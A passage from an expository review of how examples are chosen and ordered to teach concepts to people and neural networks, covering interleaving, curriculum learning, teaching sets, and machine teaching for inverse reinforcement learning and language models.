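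Qiu and colleagues then compared these choices with rules that computer scientists use to pick a small training set from a large one. The table shows three of these rules applied to a simpler case with six creatures, numbered 1 to 6, in an evenly spaced row.

| Criterion | Which set S it selects | Best pair out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypicality | The members most similar, on average, to the whole category | 3 and 4 |
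| Joint representativeness | The set with the highest Σᵢ max_{j∈S} sim(i, j) | 2 and 5 |
| Diversity | The set with the highest total distance between its members | 1 and 6 |

The formula for joint representativeness takes each category member's similarity to the most similar example in the chosen set, and adds up those similarities. It is called facility location because it also suits problems such as placing depots so that every customer has one nearby. Adding an example that nearly duplicates another raises the score little, because it brings few members any closer to an example. A fourth criterion is the sum of the scores for joint representativeness and diversity.

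The researchers measured similarity with two image-recognition networks. ResNet-50 builds its description from small patches of the picture, while ViT-B/16, a transformer, relates all parts of the picture to one another. The researchers scored each selection by its distance from the midpoint and by its spread, then calculated how far each criterion's scores were from people's, with lower numbers meaning a better match.

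| Criterion | Two examples, ResNet-50 | Two examples, ViT-B/16 | Three examples, ResNet-50 | Three examples, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypicality | 0.439 | 0.425 | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Joint representativeness | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| Diversity | 0.246 | 0.180 | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| Representativeness plus diversity | 0.143 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.040 |

Prototypicality fits badly in all four columns. Joint representativeness fits best in two and the combined criterion in the other two, so the results don't show which better describes human teachers. With three examples and ViT-B/16, even diversity alone fits almost as well, and such small differences are weak evidence when there are only 24 participants.

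The most typical creature also differed between networks. For ResNet-50 it was the midpoint of the series, as expected, since the researchers had used that network to check that each series was balanced. For ViT-B/16 it was, on average, 38% of the way along the series. A person who picks a typical example by eye may therefore choose one that is off-centre in the network's representation.

Qiu and colleagues measured which examples people chose but did not test how well anyone learned from them. The effect of those choices could depend on the learner. In the row of six, the pairs 3 and 4, 2 and 5, and 1 and 6 all average 3.5, so a learner who follows the prototype rule forms the same prototype from any of them. For a learner who follows the exemplar rule, with c at 0.5 per step, the least-supported creature has a total similarity of 0.74 if the teacher shows 2 and 5, but only 0.59 with either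 of the other pairs. The two ends, which people liked best, support the middle of the row as poorly as the typical pair supports the ends. Adding a creature from the middle, as people tended to do when they had a third choice, gives the middle more support.

A neural network may learn even more from examples that are not real members of the category. In dataset distillation, a program generates a small artificial training set to replace a large real one. Qiu and colleagues cite several studies in which models learned better from such sets than from selected real examples. They leave open whether artificial examples could also teach people.

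## Does the order of examples matter?

For some learners, order makes no difference. An airline employee who rules out every baggage limit that conflicts with the example bags is left with the same possible limits, whatever order the bags came in. Order also doesn't matter for a learner who averages the examples or stores them all equally well. But it can matter for people, because what they notice in an example depends on what they have just seen, and for neural networks, because later lessons can overwrite earlier ones.

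Most of the research concerns two decisions: whether to finish one category before starting the next, and whether to begin with easy examples.

### One category at a time, or mixed?

A teacher with four examples each of categories A, B and C can show them in blocks (A A A A B B B B C C C C) or interleave them (A B C A B C A B C A B C). In 2008 Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork compared the two orders using landscapes by 12 painters, six paintings by each. People saw the work of six painters in blocks and the work of the other six interleaved, then tried to name the painter of new pictures. They were more accurate for the painters whose work had been interleaved.

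Carvalho and Goldstone (2015), in *What you learn is more than what you see*, review evidence that spacing alone doesn't explain the benefit of interleaving. Interleaving puts gaps between examples of the same category, and people remember things better if they meet them again after a delay. But when Sean Kang and Harold Pashler put gaps between paintings by the same artist without mixing in other artists, people did no better than with ordinary blocks, and they did best with interleaving. In another experiment, an unrelated task between examples of different categories made interleaving less effective, even though it added spacing.

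Carvalho and Goldstone think learners compare each example with the one before it. In the blocked order above, nine of the 11 comparisons are within a category, so learners notice what its members share. In the interleaved order, all 11 are between categories, so learners notice what separates them. Carvalho and Goldstone tested what people learned from each order in *The sequence of study changes what is encoded during category learning*. After blocked study, people were sensitive to features that were common in a category but didn't distinguish it from the others. They didn't seem to be sensitive to these features after interleaved study.

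By this account, the best order depends on how similar the categories are. Interleaving suits very similar categories, because consecutive examples are then almost near-misses. If the categories differ in many ways, a block of varied examples from one category is more useful.

Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, combined 238 results from 59 papers, with 8,466 participants. They measured the advantage of interleaving over blocks in standard deviations, so a negative number means blocks worked better.

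| Material | Advantage of interleaving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Photographs | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
| Words | −0.39 | −0.64 to −0.14 |
| All studies | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |

An advantage of 0.42 would lift an average learner to about the 66th percentile. But results for individual samples ran from −1.37 to 1.85, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular lesson. The average may also be too high, because correcting for missing studies lowers it to 0.29. When Brunmair and Richter checked each material separately, however, only pictures of artificial objects showed signs of missing studies. They found no reliable effect either way for explanatory texts. The result for words comes from a handful of studies and may be due more to the tasks used in them than to the words.

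Interleaving helped more when the categories resembled each other, as Carvalho and Goldstone would predict. It also helped more when members of the same category differed. Brunmair and Richter count this second result as further support for Carvalho and Goldstone's account, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that blocks help people find what dissimilar members of a category share.

### Why networks forget

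In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) had about 200 adults plant trees in two virtual gardens. In one garden a tree's growth depended on how leafy it was, and in the other on how branchy it was. Participants had to work this out from which trees grew. Everyone had 200 practice trials in each garden. One group finished all 200 in one garden before moving to the other, while another group switched between gardens at random.

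"Blocked" here means one rule at a time. Every block included both trees to plant and trees to reject, so participants could still compare the two categories. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that interleaving different painters' work helps.

The test used new trees, switched at random between gardens and gave no feedback. Participants who had trained in long blocks had switched gardens only once before, but they did 0.47 standard deviations better than those who had trained on a random mixture. Those who had trained on the mixture were more likely to blend the two rules into one and use it in both gardens. When the researchers changed the rules so that each depended on a combination of leafiness and branchiness, the groups were about equally accurate.

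*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* used stories instead of trees. People read 200 short stories one sentence at a time and guessed what would happen next. The café where a story began determined which sequence of events was likely, but again nobody told them this. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) reports that in an experiment of this kind, people who trained in blocks did much better, while a standard recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, does much better with interleaving.

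Flesch and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained an image-recognition network on the gardens. The network quickly became almost perfect at both gardens when they were interleaved. Its accuracy fell to chance after each switch when training was blocked, a failure called catastrophic forgetting.

The cause lies in how training changes a network's weights. Each update follows the rule

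w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights, L for the error on the current examples, ∇L for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Earlier examples appear nowhere in the formula. If an update reduces today's error by ruining yesterday's answers, nothing in the rule prevents it.

Suppose one weight should be 1 for the first garden and −1 for the second, and each update moves it a tenth of the way towards the current garden's value. It starts at 0 and reaches 0.995 after 50 updates in the first garden. Seven updates in the second garden turn it negative, and after 50 it is about −0.99, so the network has lost what this weight stored about the first garden.

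If the gardens alternate, this weight stays near zero and doesn't help in either. To do well in both, the network has to use the picture of the garden to switch between weights. Interleaved training encourages this because an update that helps one garden but harms the other causes errors on the next trial. During a block the picture never changes, so using it doesn't reduce errors. Even an explicit signal of which task the network is doing may not be enough for it to learn to switch. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a small network that received such a signal but, after blocked training, still responded to the first task as if it were the second.

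Prior knowledge can reduce how much a network forgets when it is taught in blocks. Flesch and colleagues first trained a network to reproduce unlabeled pictures of trees, using a method that made it represent each tree by its leafiness and branchiness. When they used those representations to teach the gardening task in blocks, the network forgot less, though it still forgot. People showed a similar pattern. A new group arranged the trees by similarity before training, and those whose arrangements reflected leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocks.

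Most large networks already have a lot of prior knowledge when a developer starts to teach them a new concept. This may reduce forgetting, but it doesn't change the update rule. If a developer trains a model on honesty for a week and then on politeness for a week, the model may forget some of what it learned about honesty. Mixing the two sets of examples would largely avoid this risk.

### Order within a prompt

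Examples in a prompt don't change the weights, so a new example can't overwrite an old one. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, can draw on every example in the prompt when it answers. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) tested whether this leads to different order effects.

One of their tasks came from an experiment in which people learned the positions of coloured animals on a grid. Colour determined the column and animal determined the row, or the other way round. There were 25 combinations of five colours and five animals, but learners saw only nine: all the animals in one colour, and one animal in all the colours. A learner who had seen where the blue elephant and the red alligator belonged could work out the position of the blue alligator. In the blocked order, learners saw all the examples of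 the single colour before those of the single animal, or the reverse. In the interleaved order, they saw the same nine examples in a random sequence. In the blocked group, 47 of 58 people could place new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 in the interleaved group.

Russin and colleagues gave the nine examples to two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, as text in a prompt. Like people, both did better with the blocked order. A small transformer that learned the task from scratch through weight updates learned the nine examples better when they were interleaved, but it failed on the 16 new combinations after training in either order.

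The lack of overwriting explains why the language models didn't need interleaving, but not why they learned better from blocks. To find out why, the researchers trained small transformers on many related tasks until they could learn a new one from examples in context. These networks also learned better from blocks, because their practice tasks had been blocked and not because transformers have a built-in need for blocks. In an earlier version of the work, *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (2024), the researchers speculate that language models learn better from blocks because the human writing they are trained on tends to put related things next to each other.

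If so, a model with different training could do better with a different order. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are also several generations old, and a grid of coloured animals is very different from a prompt about honest answers. Trying several orders of the same examples takes little effort and is a better guide for a particular model than either result.

The two kinds of learning also affect each other. When Russin and colleagues let a network learn from context and update its weights at the same time, it made few errors on a simple rule presented in blocks, so its weights hardly changed. When the rule combined several features, context helped less, errors caused larger weight updates, and interleaving became the better order. This matches an earlier experiment with people, in which blocking had an advantage of 0.47 standard deviations when a simple rule separated the categories, and interleaving had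 an advantage of 0.33 when no simple rule did.

When the network learns easily from context, it retains little once the examples are gone. When the researchers randomly hid some of the examples during training, the network learned more slowly and made more errors, but it later remembered more without any examples present. A developer who wants a model to retain a concept may therefore gain little from training examples that come with enough context to reveal the answer.

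Whether a learner picks up a rule or memorises cases also depends on how often examples recur. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) showed people a ring of pictures and numbers, with one of the pictures repeated in the middle. The correct number was always three places clockwise from that picture's position in the ring. Participants could learn that rule or memorise a number for each picture.

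When all the pictures were equally common in training, people scored 86% on applying the rule to new pictures and 7% on memory. When a few pictures dominated, they scored 17% on the rule and 97% on memory. Small transformers showed the same trade-off. With a mixture of varied and repeated pictures, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both the rule and the numbers.

The researchers then kept the same mixture of examples but changed their order. People who saw the varied pictures first were better at the rule than people who saw the repeated ones first, and no worse at remembering the numbers. The transformers learned whatever the first half of training favoured and lost it during the second half. They did worse with any order that separated the two kinds of example than when the two were mixed.

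### Easy examples first

People who teach a machine often start with easy examples, and there is evidence that this order helps human learners. Many Japanese adults can't hear the difference between the English words "rock" and "lock". McCandliss, Fiez and colleagues (2002), in *Success and failure in teaching the [r]-[l] contrast to Japanese adults*, started from a Hebbian model of learning, in which connections between brain cells grow stronger when the cells are active together. If a listener hears both words as the same sound, each repetition strengthens that response, so practice could entrench the confusion. For some listeners, the researchers therefore exaggerated the difference until it could be heard, then reduced the exaggeration as the listeners improved. Other listeners heard a fixed pair that English speakers could easily tell apart but they could not.

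Without feedback, the listeners who started with exaggerated sounds improved, but those who heard the fixed pair did not. With feedback, both groups learned, so an easy start may matter most when nobody corrects the learner. In supervised learning every example has a label, so this reason for starting with easy examples doesn't apply.

Irrelevant variation is another reason to start with easy examples. In *When Does Fading Enhance Perceptual Category Learning?* (2013), Harold Pashler and Michael Mozer taught people to sort lines by length, starting with large differences and gradually reducing them. This made the training easier, but people did no better on the final test than those who had practised on hard cases. When the lines also varied in ways that didn't matter, the gradual approach greatly improved test results. An employee who already knows that length decides where a bag goes can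 learn the limit from bags of 54 and 56 cm, but one who is also wondering about colour and wheels may need to see a much larger difference to notice that length matters.

Sumit Basu and Janara Christensen's *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans* (2013) suggests that teachers should consider more than difficulty when ordering examples. They taught 54 people two artificial classification tasks, and people improved most when the teaching combined easy-to-hard order with a running estimate of which kinds of case the learner had already mastered. Sorting by difficulty alone can leave a learner with plenty of practice on some kinds of case and none on others.

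Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, tested people and networks on tasks with the same structure. The 200 human participants watched coloured dots drift up or down and pressed one of two keys. One key was correct for yellow dots moving up or blue dots moving down, and the other for yellow dots moving down or blue dots moving up. Trials were easy when all the dots moved together and hard when only 40% did. The networks had only four hidden units, and random noise added to their input made trials harder. Everyone took a test of hard trials, and the table shows how many scored above 65%.

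| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 60% | 11.5% |
| Mixed difficulty | 40% | 1.1% |
| Hard throughout | 30% | 0% |
| Mixed difficulty, blocked by colour or direction | 16% | 0% |

The blocked group might have seen mostly yellow dots at first and mostly blue ones later. The rule "up means the left key" then works well until the colour changes, when it becomes wrong. Most of these participants were doing well by the end of training, yet few passed the test. Strittmatter and colleagues explain that blocks help people learn separate tasks, but this task required them to combine colour and direction. It may also matter that the new lesson contradicted the old one, since the same direction of movement changed its meaning, whereas in the gardens people moved from one feature to another.

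After a thousand times as much further training on hard trials, networks that had started with mixed or hard trials caught up with those trained in easy-to-hard order, but networks that had started with blocks never did. Strittmatter and colleagues cite an earlier study of a similar task that found no significant benefit from easy-to-hard training in a deep network. Results from networks with four hidden units are therefore weak evidence about large modern models.

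### Ordering data for large networks

Researchers have long tried training machines on easy examples before hard ones. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the idea its usual name in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They taught a network to recognise shapes, first with regular ones such as squares and circles, then with rectangles and ellipses. They also trained a language model on text that used only the most common words, and added rarer words in stages. Both models learned better than with ordinary training.

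But a curriculum of this kind changes the amount of data as well as its order, because the network starts with a small set of examples that grows. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur separated the two effects by also growing the training set in random order. On standard image-recognition datasets, random order did at least as well as easy-to-hard order, so the order itself seemed to contribute nothing. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

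*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language-model pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Its measures of difficulty included a text's length, the variety of its vocabulary and how compressible it was. In three of the ordered runs, the model reached its best performance early and then got worse as the hardest texts arrived. The researchers then trained new models on only the texts these models had seen up to their best point, in shuffled order. The new models did better than one trained on all the data in random order, so part of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest texts. But the models trained on the same texts in order of difficulty did better still.

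This is evidence that order can help in pretraining, but the comparison gives the ordered models an advantage. The researchers chose runs that had peaked early and cut the data exactly at the peak, and any peak is partly luck. A stricter comparison would fix the stopping point in advance and repeat both kinds of run several times.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty, using Pythia, a family of open language models. All the models went through the same broad phases of learning. In the smaller models, random order led to noisier updates and more signs of instability late in training, but these differences were smaller in larger models. The study can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the training text came from many sources and sorting it by difficulty partly sorted it by source. An easy-to-hard order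 can therefore unintentionally become a blocked order, which risks forgetting.

"Easy" also means different things in these experiments. Pashler and Mozer's easy lines were easy for people to tell apart, whereas *Beyond Random Sampling* used a formula to decide which texts were easy. Such formulas can rate the same text differently, and their ratings can differ from any reader's judgment. A long price list is hard if difficulty is measured by length, but easy if it is measured by variety of vocabulary. A short mathematical proof may count as easy on both measures and still be harder to follow than the price list.

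In reinforcement learning, the model's own results provide a more direct measure. Some methods have a model attempt the same problem several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

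1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.5 this is over 99%. At p = 0.01 it is about 8%, so most of the work on such a problem is wasted until the model improves. Starting with easier problems avoids that waste, but the formula also gives about 8% at p = 0.99, so staying with easy problems too long is just as wasteful. Because p changes during training, a developer would do better to keep measuring it than to sort the problems once at the start.

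## What is the smallest set of examples that teaches a concept?

If bag lengths come in whole centimetres, a teacher can show the airline employee the exact limit with two bags. A 55 cm bag goes into the cabin, a 56 cm bag goes to the hold, and 55 cm is the only limit that fits both decisions. The two bags are a teaching set, a set of examples that only the target concept fits.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, used teaching sets to measure how hard a class of concepts is to teach. Each concept in the class has a smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension is the size of that set for the hardest concept:

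TD(C) = max_{c∈C} min_{T∈𝒯(c)} |T|

Here C is the class of concepts the learner considers possible, 𝒯(c) contains every teaching set for the concept c, and |T| is the number of examples in T. For baggage limits in whole centimetres, the teaching dimension is two.

Goldman and Kearns require a teaching set to work for every learner that picks a rule consistent with the examples. This rules out codes that a teacher and learner agree on beforehand, such as letting a single 55 cm bag mean "the limit is 55 cm".

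### Two examples or a thousand

Now suppose a bag can be any length up to a metre, and the employee has to learn the limit to within a millimetre. Zhu and colleagues compare three ways of learning a boundary like this.

With n random bags, the longest accepted bag is on average about 1/n of a metre below the limit, and the shortest refused bag is about 1/n of a metre above it. The employee knows only that the limit lies between them. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so reducing it to a millimetre takes roughly 1,000 bags.

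An employee who can choose which bags to ask about does much better. They start in the middle, at 50 cm, and each answer rules out half of the remaining range. After n questions the range is 1/2ⁿ of a metre, so ten questions bring it below a millimetre.

A teacher who knows the limit shows two bags, one 54.95 cm and the other 55.05 cm. If the employee needs ten times the precision, learning from random examples takes about ten times as many examples and the questioner has to ask four more questions, but the teacher still needs only two bags.

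The two bags also have to match in every other way the employee might think relevant. When a teacher can't arrange that, it can be better to start with examples far from the limit. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) showed this, and human teachers often do it.

### How the number depends on the candidate rules

| Candidate rules | Examples needed, at most |
|---|---|
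| A limit on one measurement, in whole units | 2 |
| A minimum and a maximum for each of d measurements, in whole units | 2d + 2 |
| r of n yes-or-no features required or forbidden, the rest ignored | r + 2, or n + 1 if every feature matters |
| Any division of m kinds of case into members and non-members | m |

The third row covers the near-miss lessons described earlier, in which two dissimilar members and one near-miss for each required feature taught the concept. Goldman and Kearns proved that no smaller set is enough. For example, the employee with 81 candidate rules can learn the target "small and soft" from four bags. An accepted bag leaves 16 rules, and a second accepted bag that differs in colour and wheels leaves four. A large, soft bag that goes to the hold leaves two, and a small, hard one that also goes to the hold leaves only the target. An employee who makes no assumptions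 has to see all 16 kinds of bag.

A simple rule can also take many examples to teach. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bag, and the employee thinks the airline either accepts everything or refuses exactly one kind. If it refuses one kind, a single example of that kind teaches the rule. But if it accepts everything, the teacher has to show all 100, because each accepted bag rules out only one possible exception. A developer who wants a chatbot to be honest in every kind of conversation may face a similar problem, since an honest answer in one kind doesn't rule out an exception in another. The problem is less serious if the model's own bias favours rules without exceptions.

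A small teaching set can be hard to find even when one exists. Each example rules out some of the target's rivals, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is equivalent to set cover, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. A teacher can get reasonably close to the minimum by always picking the example that rules out the most remaining rivals. With 1,000 rivals, this greedy method never uses more than about 7.5 times the minimum number of examples.

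### The teacher has to know the learner

Many learners don't treat all consistent rules alike, and a teacher who knows which rule a learner will pick can often use fewer examples. Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as one problem inside another:

minimise TeachingCost(D)

subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

In the inner problem, the learner fits a model θ̂ to a set of examples D. In the outer problem, the teacher chooses D to bring θ̂ within a tolerance ε of the target model. The teacher may minimize the number of examples or, for preference pairs, the price of the labels. An attacker who tampers with training data solves the same problem with a harmful target.

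A support vector machine shows how much the inner problem matters. This learner separates two categories with the line that leaves the widest gap on either side. Suppose an airline accepts a bag if x + 2y is at most 10, where x is its length in tens of centimetres and y is its weight in units of 5 kg. The teacher picks a point on the boundary, such as (4, 3), and moves an equal distance from it in both directions, at right angles to the boundary, to get a bag at (3, 1), which the airline accepts, and a bag at (5, 5), which it refuses. The widest-gap line between two points crosses the segment joining them at its midpoint and at right angles, so the learner arrives at exactly x + 2y = 10. With more than two measurements the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, but two examples are still enough, whereas the number of random examples a learner needs grows with the number of measurements.

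Many other lines also separate those two bags, so the pair teaches the rule only to a learner that picks the line with the widest gap. The result also depends on how the learner records the bags. If it measures weight in kilograms, the same two bags are at (3, 5) and (5, 25), and the widest-gap line becomes x + 10y = 154. This learner rejects almost any bag over about 15 kg, and length barely affects its decisions.

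Zhu and colleagues also show what happens when the teacher of a ridge regression learner is wrong about λ, the strength of the learner's preference for small slopes. The target is a slope of 1. The teacher believes λ is 1 and shows the exaggerated example x = 1, y = 2. If λ is really 2, the learner learns a slope of 2/3. A learner that knew about the teacher's mistake could change the example to x = 1, y = 3 and learn the correct slope.

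People also differ from the ideal learner, and Patil and colleagues measured what happens when a teacher ignores this. They computed the best 20 examples for teaching each of their two simulated learners to sort lines into two categories by length. One learner had limited retrieval, and the other had almost unlimited retrieval.

For the limited learner, the best set put each category's examples in a tight clump far from the boundary. For the other learner, many sets were equally good as long as the two innermost examples were the same distance from the boundary. The table shows the predicted error rates on new lines; the lowest possible rate is 21.6%.

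| Training set | Limited retrieval | Almost unlimited retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Evenly spread | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

The researchers then trained 600 people, each on one of these four kinds of set, and had them sort 60 lines without feedback. People trained on far clumps or evenly spread examples did best, with no reliable difference between the two. Those trained on near clumps did worse than those trained on random examples, even though the random sets contained inconsistent labels and the near clumps did not.

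A teacher who applied the reasoning about the 54.95 and 55.05 cm bags to these people would therefore have chosen the worst of the four sets. The participants could see the differences in length, since 97% of them could say which of two lines from the near clumps was longer when the lines were side by side. But in training they saw one line at a time and had to compare it with memories.

A computed teaching set can also fall short because the model used to compute it is incomplete. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* describes an experiment in which people learned the patterns behind a set of necklaces. Examples from a model of helpful teaching worked better than those from a model without a teaching goal, but examples other people picked worked best.

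Teachers can reduce this risk by updating their picture of the learner as they teach. In *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS*, a program trained mice by estimating from each mouse's choices how the mouse was making decisions. After every trial, the program revised its estimate and picked the next trial to bring the mouse closer to the target behavior.

### Demonstrations that pin down a reward

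An inverse reinforcement learner infers a reward function from demonstrations. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each tile it crosses and c points for each square of carpet. If it crosses three extra tiles in one demonstration to avoid a square of carpet, c must be at least 3. If it crosses a square of carpet in another to save six tiles, c can be at most 6. Each demonstration sets one bound on c, and together they place it between 3 and 6.

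Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm to choose such demonstrations. Every time the demonstrator takes action a in situation s when it could have taken action b, the learner can infer that

w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

Here w lists the reward for each feature, such as tile or carpet. μ(s,a) lists how much of each feature the robot can expect to meet if it takes action a and then carries on as the demonstrator would, with later steps counting for less. The algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching or SCOT, works as follows:

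1. It computes the best action in every situation under the true reward.
2. It writes an inequality for every comparison between a best action and an alternative. Together, the inequalities describe all the reward functions that make this behaviour optimal.
3. It deletes redundant inequalities. If c is at least 3, for example, there is no need to show that it is at least 2.
4. It generates demonstrations from each possible starting point and records which of the remaining inequalities each one would reveal.
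5. It picks the demonstration that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeats this until it has covered them all.

An earlier method, by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes, picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of the set of possible reward functions. Brown and Niekum compared it with SCOT on 20 random grids of 81 cells, where each demonstration was a single action. On average, SCOT chose 17.2 actions in about a second, and the learner then acted wrongly in 0.7% of cells. The most thorough version of the older method took almost three hours and stopped after 8.5 actions, and its learner acted wrongly in 18.6% of cells.

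The older method can stop too soon because a set of reward functions can have zero volume and still contain many functions. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner can infer that their values are exactly equal. The remaining reward functions then form a flat slice with zero volume, so the method stops even if the slice is large.

Brown and Niekum prove an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For greedy methods, this usually means that the chosen demonstrations cover at least 63% as many inequalities as the best selection of the same size. The proof assumes that the demonstrations contain no errors, which is hard for a human teacher to achieve.

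SCOT also teaches the reward only as precisely as one environment requires. If the robot would take the same routes in its building whether c is 3.5 or 5, SCOT won't distinguish between the two values. But in a new building where avoiding a square of carpet takes four extra tiles, a robot that learned 3.5 will cross the carpet and one that learned 5 will go round. A developer who wants the learned values to hold in new places needs demonstrations from more than one environment.

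A learner that copies actions without inferring a reward needs its own teaching set. For a simple learner of this kind, *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest set is NP-hard. It also gives an efficient method for finding a small set, whose worst-case excess over the smallest possible size grows only with the logarithm of the number of available actions.

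SCOT chooses all its demonstrations in advance. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) instead let the teacher watch the learner and pick each demonstration in response. One teacher knew exactly how the learner updated its reward estimate, while another had only a noisy view of the learner's current behaviour. In a simulated driving task, the less informed teacher did almost as well as the fully informed one, and both taught much faster than a teacher who picked demonstrations at random. But the proof that the learner would reach the target covers only the fully informed teacher.

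### When the learner can't see what matters

The delivery robot can learn to avoid carpet only if it can tell carpet from tile. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies learners that can't see everything the reward depends on.

In one example, an agent moves along a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. It does best by going to the right-hand end and moving back and forth between the last two cells, which earns an average of 0.75 per step. But the learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell, so it can't distinguish this from doing the same at the left-hand end, which earns an average of −0.75.

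The teacher can limit how much the learner can lose by demonstrating a behavior that earns less reward. If the teacher moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to the right, it earns 0.25 per step, and a learner that copies this in the wrong direction earns −0.25. The learner still can't tell which direction is right.

Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

ρ(A; w*) = max ⟨w*, v⟩, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

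The matrix A describes what the learner can see, and w* is the vector of true reward weights, scaled to length 1. Each v is a difference the learner can't detect in how much of each feature the agent encounters. The result is the length of the part of w* that the learner can't see, which ranges from 0 when nothing that affects the reward is hidden to 1 when everything that affects it is. In the five-cell example it is 1, because the only visible cell has a reward of zero. A sensor for the right-hand cell would reduce it to √(1.5/2.5), or about 0.77, and adding one for the left-hand cell as well would reduce it to about 0.45.

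The researchers prove that the gap between the teacher's true performance and the learner's is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam

The first term depends on how closely the learner imitates what it can see. Here ε is the remaining difference, and σ(A) corrects for the scale of the learner's measurements. In the second term, diam is the largest possible difference between two ways of behaving, measured by the features they encounter. More demonstrations can shrink only the first term.

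Their algorithm therefore teaches features as well as behaviour. In each round, the teacher picks the available feature that would reduce the teaching risk most and makes it visible to the learner, which then learns from the demonstrations again. This could mean giving a robot a new sensor or pointing out something a person had overlooked. In simulations on grids of 400 cells, the algorithm did much better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's training with every possible feature. Learners often did well even when the teaching risk was high, so the bound can be very pessimistic.

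The teacher has to know the true reward weights to compute the teaching risk, and nobody can write those down for something like honesty. The problem that teaching risk measures can still arise with language models. If raters check answers against a document the model doesn't have, their ratings depend on a feature the model can't observe, and it may learn to imitate the style of accurate answers instead.

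### Language models that make mistakes

A language model may misjudge whether a rule fits an example, so even carefully chosen examples can fail to teach the concept. Suppose a learner permanently discards any rule that seems to conflict with an example, and each check has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. After 20 examples, the chance that it has discarded the correct rule is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

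Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, adapt the idea of a teaching set to such learners. They ask for a set S that satisfies

P[sim(L(S), c*) ≥ q] ≥ p

With a probability of at least p, the learner must pick a rule L(S) that agrees with the target c* on at least a share q of cases. This favours examples that the learner can check reliably. For instance, 13 is a better counter-example for ruling out "prime numbers" than a large prime that the learner might not recognise as prime.

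Telle and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with its reasoning set to a minimum. The possible concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The researchers first measured how often the model misjudged whether each number from 1 to 1,000 was divisible by each of the five. Then they gave it one number and asked which of the five divided it. The model chose the wrong concept less than 10% of the time for numbers it had judged reliably, but for other numbers the error rate was often above 50% and sometimes reached 100%. Misjudging divisibility still predicted failure, but less strongly, when the lesson required one positive example and one counter-example.

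The single-example lesson is so similar to the divisibility checks that some link between them was almost inevitable. The weaker result with two examples is therefore more informative. Stronger models made almost no mistakes on this arithmetic, but they could still make mistakes with a concept like "misleading answer", which is much harder to check.

Telle and colleagues also give algorithms for finding these teaching sets, but the time they need grows steeply with the size of the set.

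Other recent work uses ideas from machine teaching to speed up training, without looking for the smallest possible set of examples. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly select the examples on which the model's output is furthest from the correct one. This cut fine-tuning time for language models by 13% without reducing accuracy. A wrongly labelled example can also produce a large error, so the method may need clean data.

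*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) covers how to choose a source of written reasoning to train a model on, whereas Zhang and colleagues choose which problems the model practises. The paper recommends the source whose opening words are already most predictable to the student. The two recommendations appear opposed, but a student might benefit from a problem it gets wrong and a solution in a style it can follow.

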